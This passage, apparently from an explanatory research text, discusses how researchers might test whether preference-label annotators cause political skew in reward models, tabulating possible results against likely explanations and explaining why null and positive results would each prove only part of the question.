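Several later results would also weaken the explanation.

| Result | More likely explanation |
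|---|---|
| The gap stays the same whoever labels the pairs, but changes with the base model | The base model |
| The gap remains after removing all political pairs | The base model, or features learned from other subjects |
| Different labels change the gap no more than a new seed does | Chance in training |
| The gap disappears when both answers are rewrites | Style |
| Errors increase equally in both directions | Less accurate labels |
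| Changing the reports leaves the labels unchanged, though annotators read them | Something other than the reports |

For the rows in which nothing changes, the researchers would need to show that the trial could have detected an effect. The deliberately one-sided labels should produce a clear gap, and the confidence interval for the real groups should fall within the range they had declared negligible beforehand. A wide interval that includes zero wouldn't be enough.

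A null result would also rule out only the part of the data that the trial varied as a cause. The prompts, answers and instructions stay fixed, and any of them could skew the scores. For instance, if every answer leaned secular, American and Nigerian annotators might produce nearly identical reward models, and the skew would still come from the training data.

A positive result would show that labels can cause a skew, but not that they did so in a particular released model. To test that, researchers would need the model's original preference pairs. The Skywork pairs that Christian and colleagues used are one candidate. Researchers could have new groups of annotators relabel the political pairs, retrain from the same starting model, and see whether the original gap changes.
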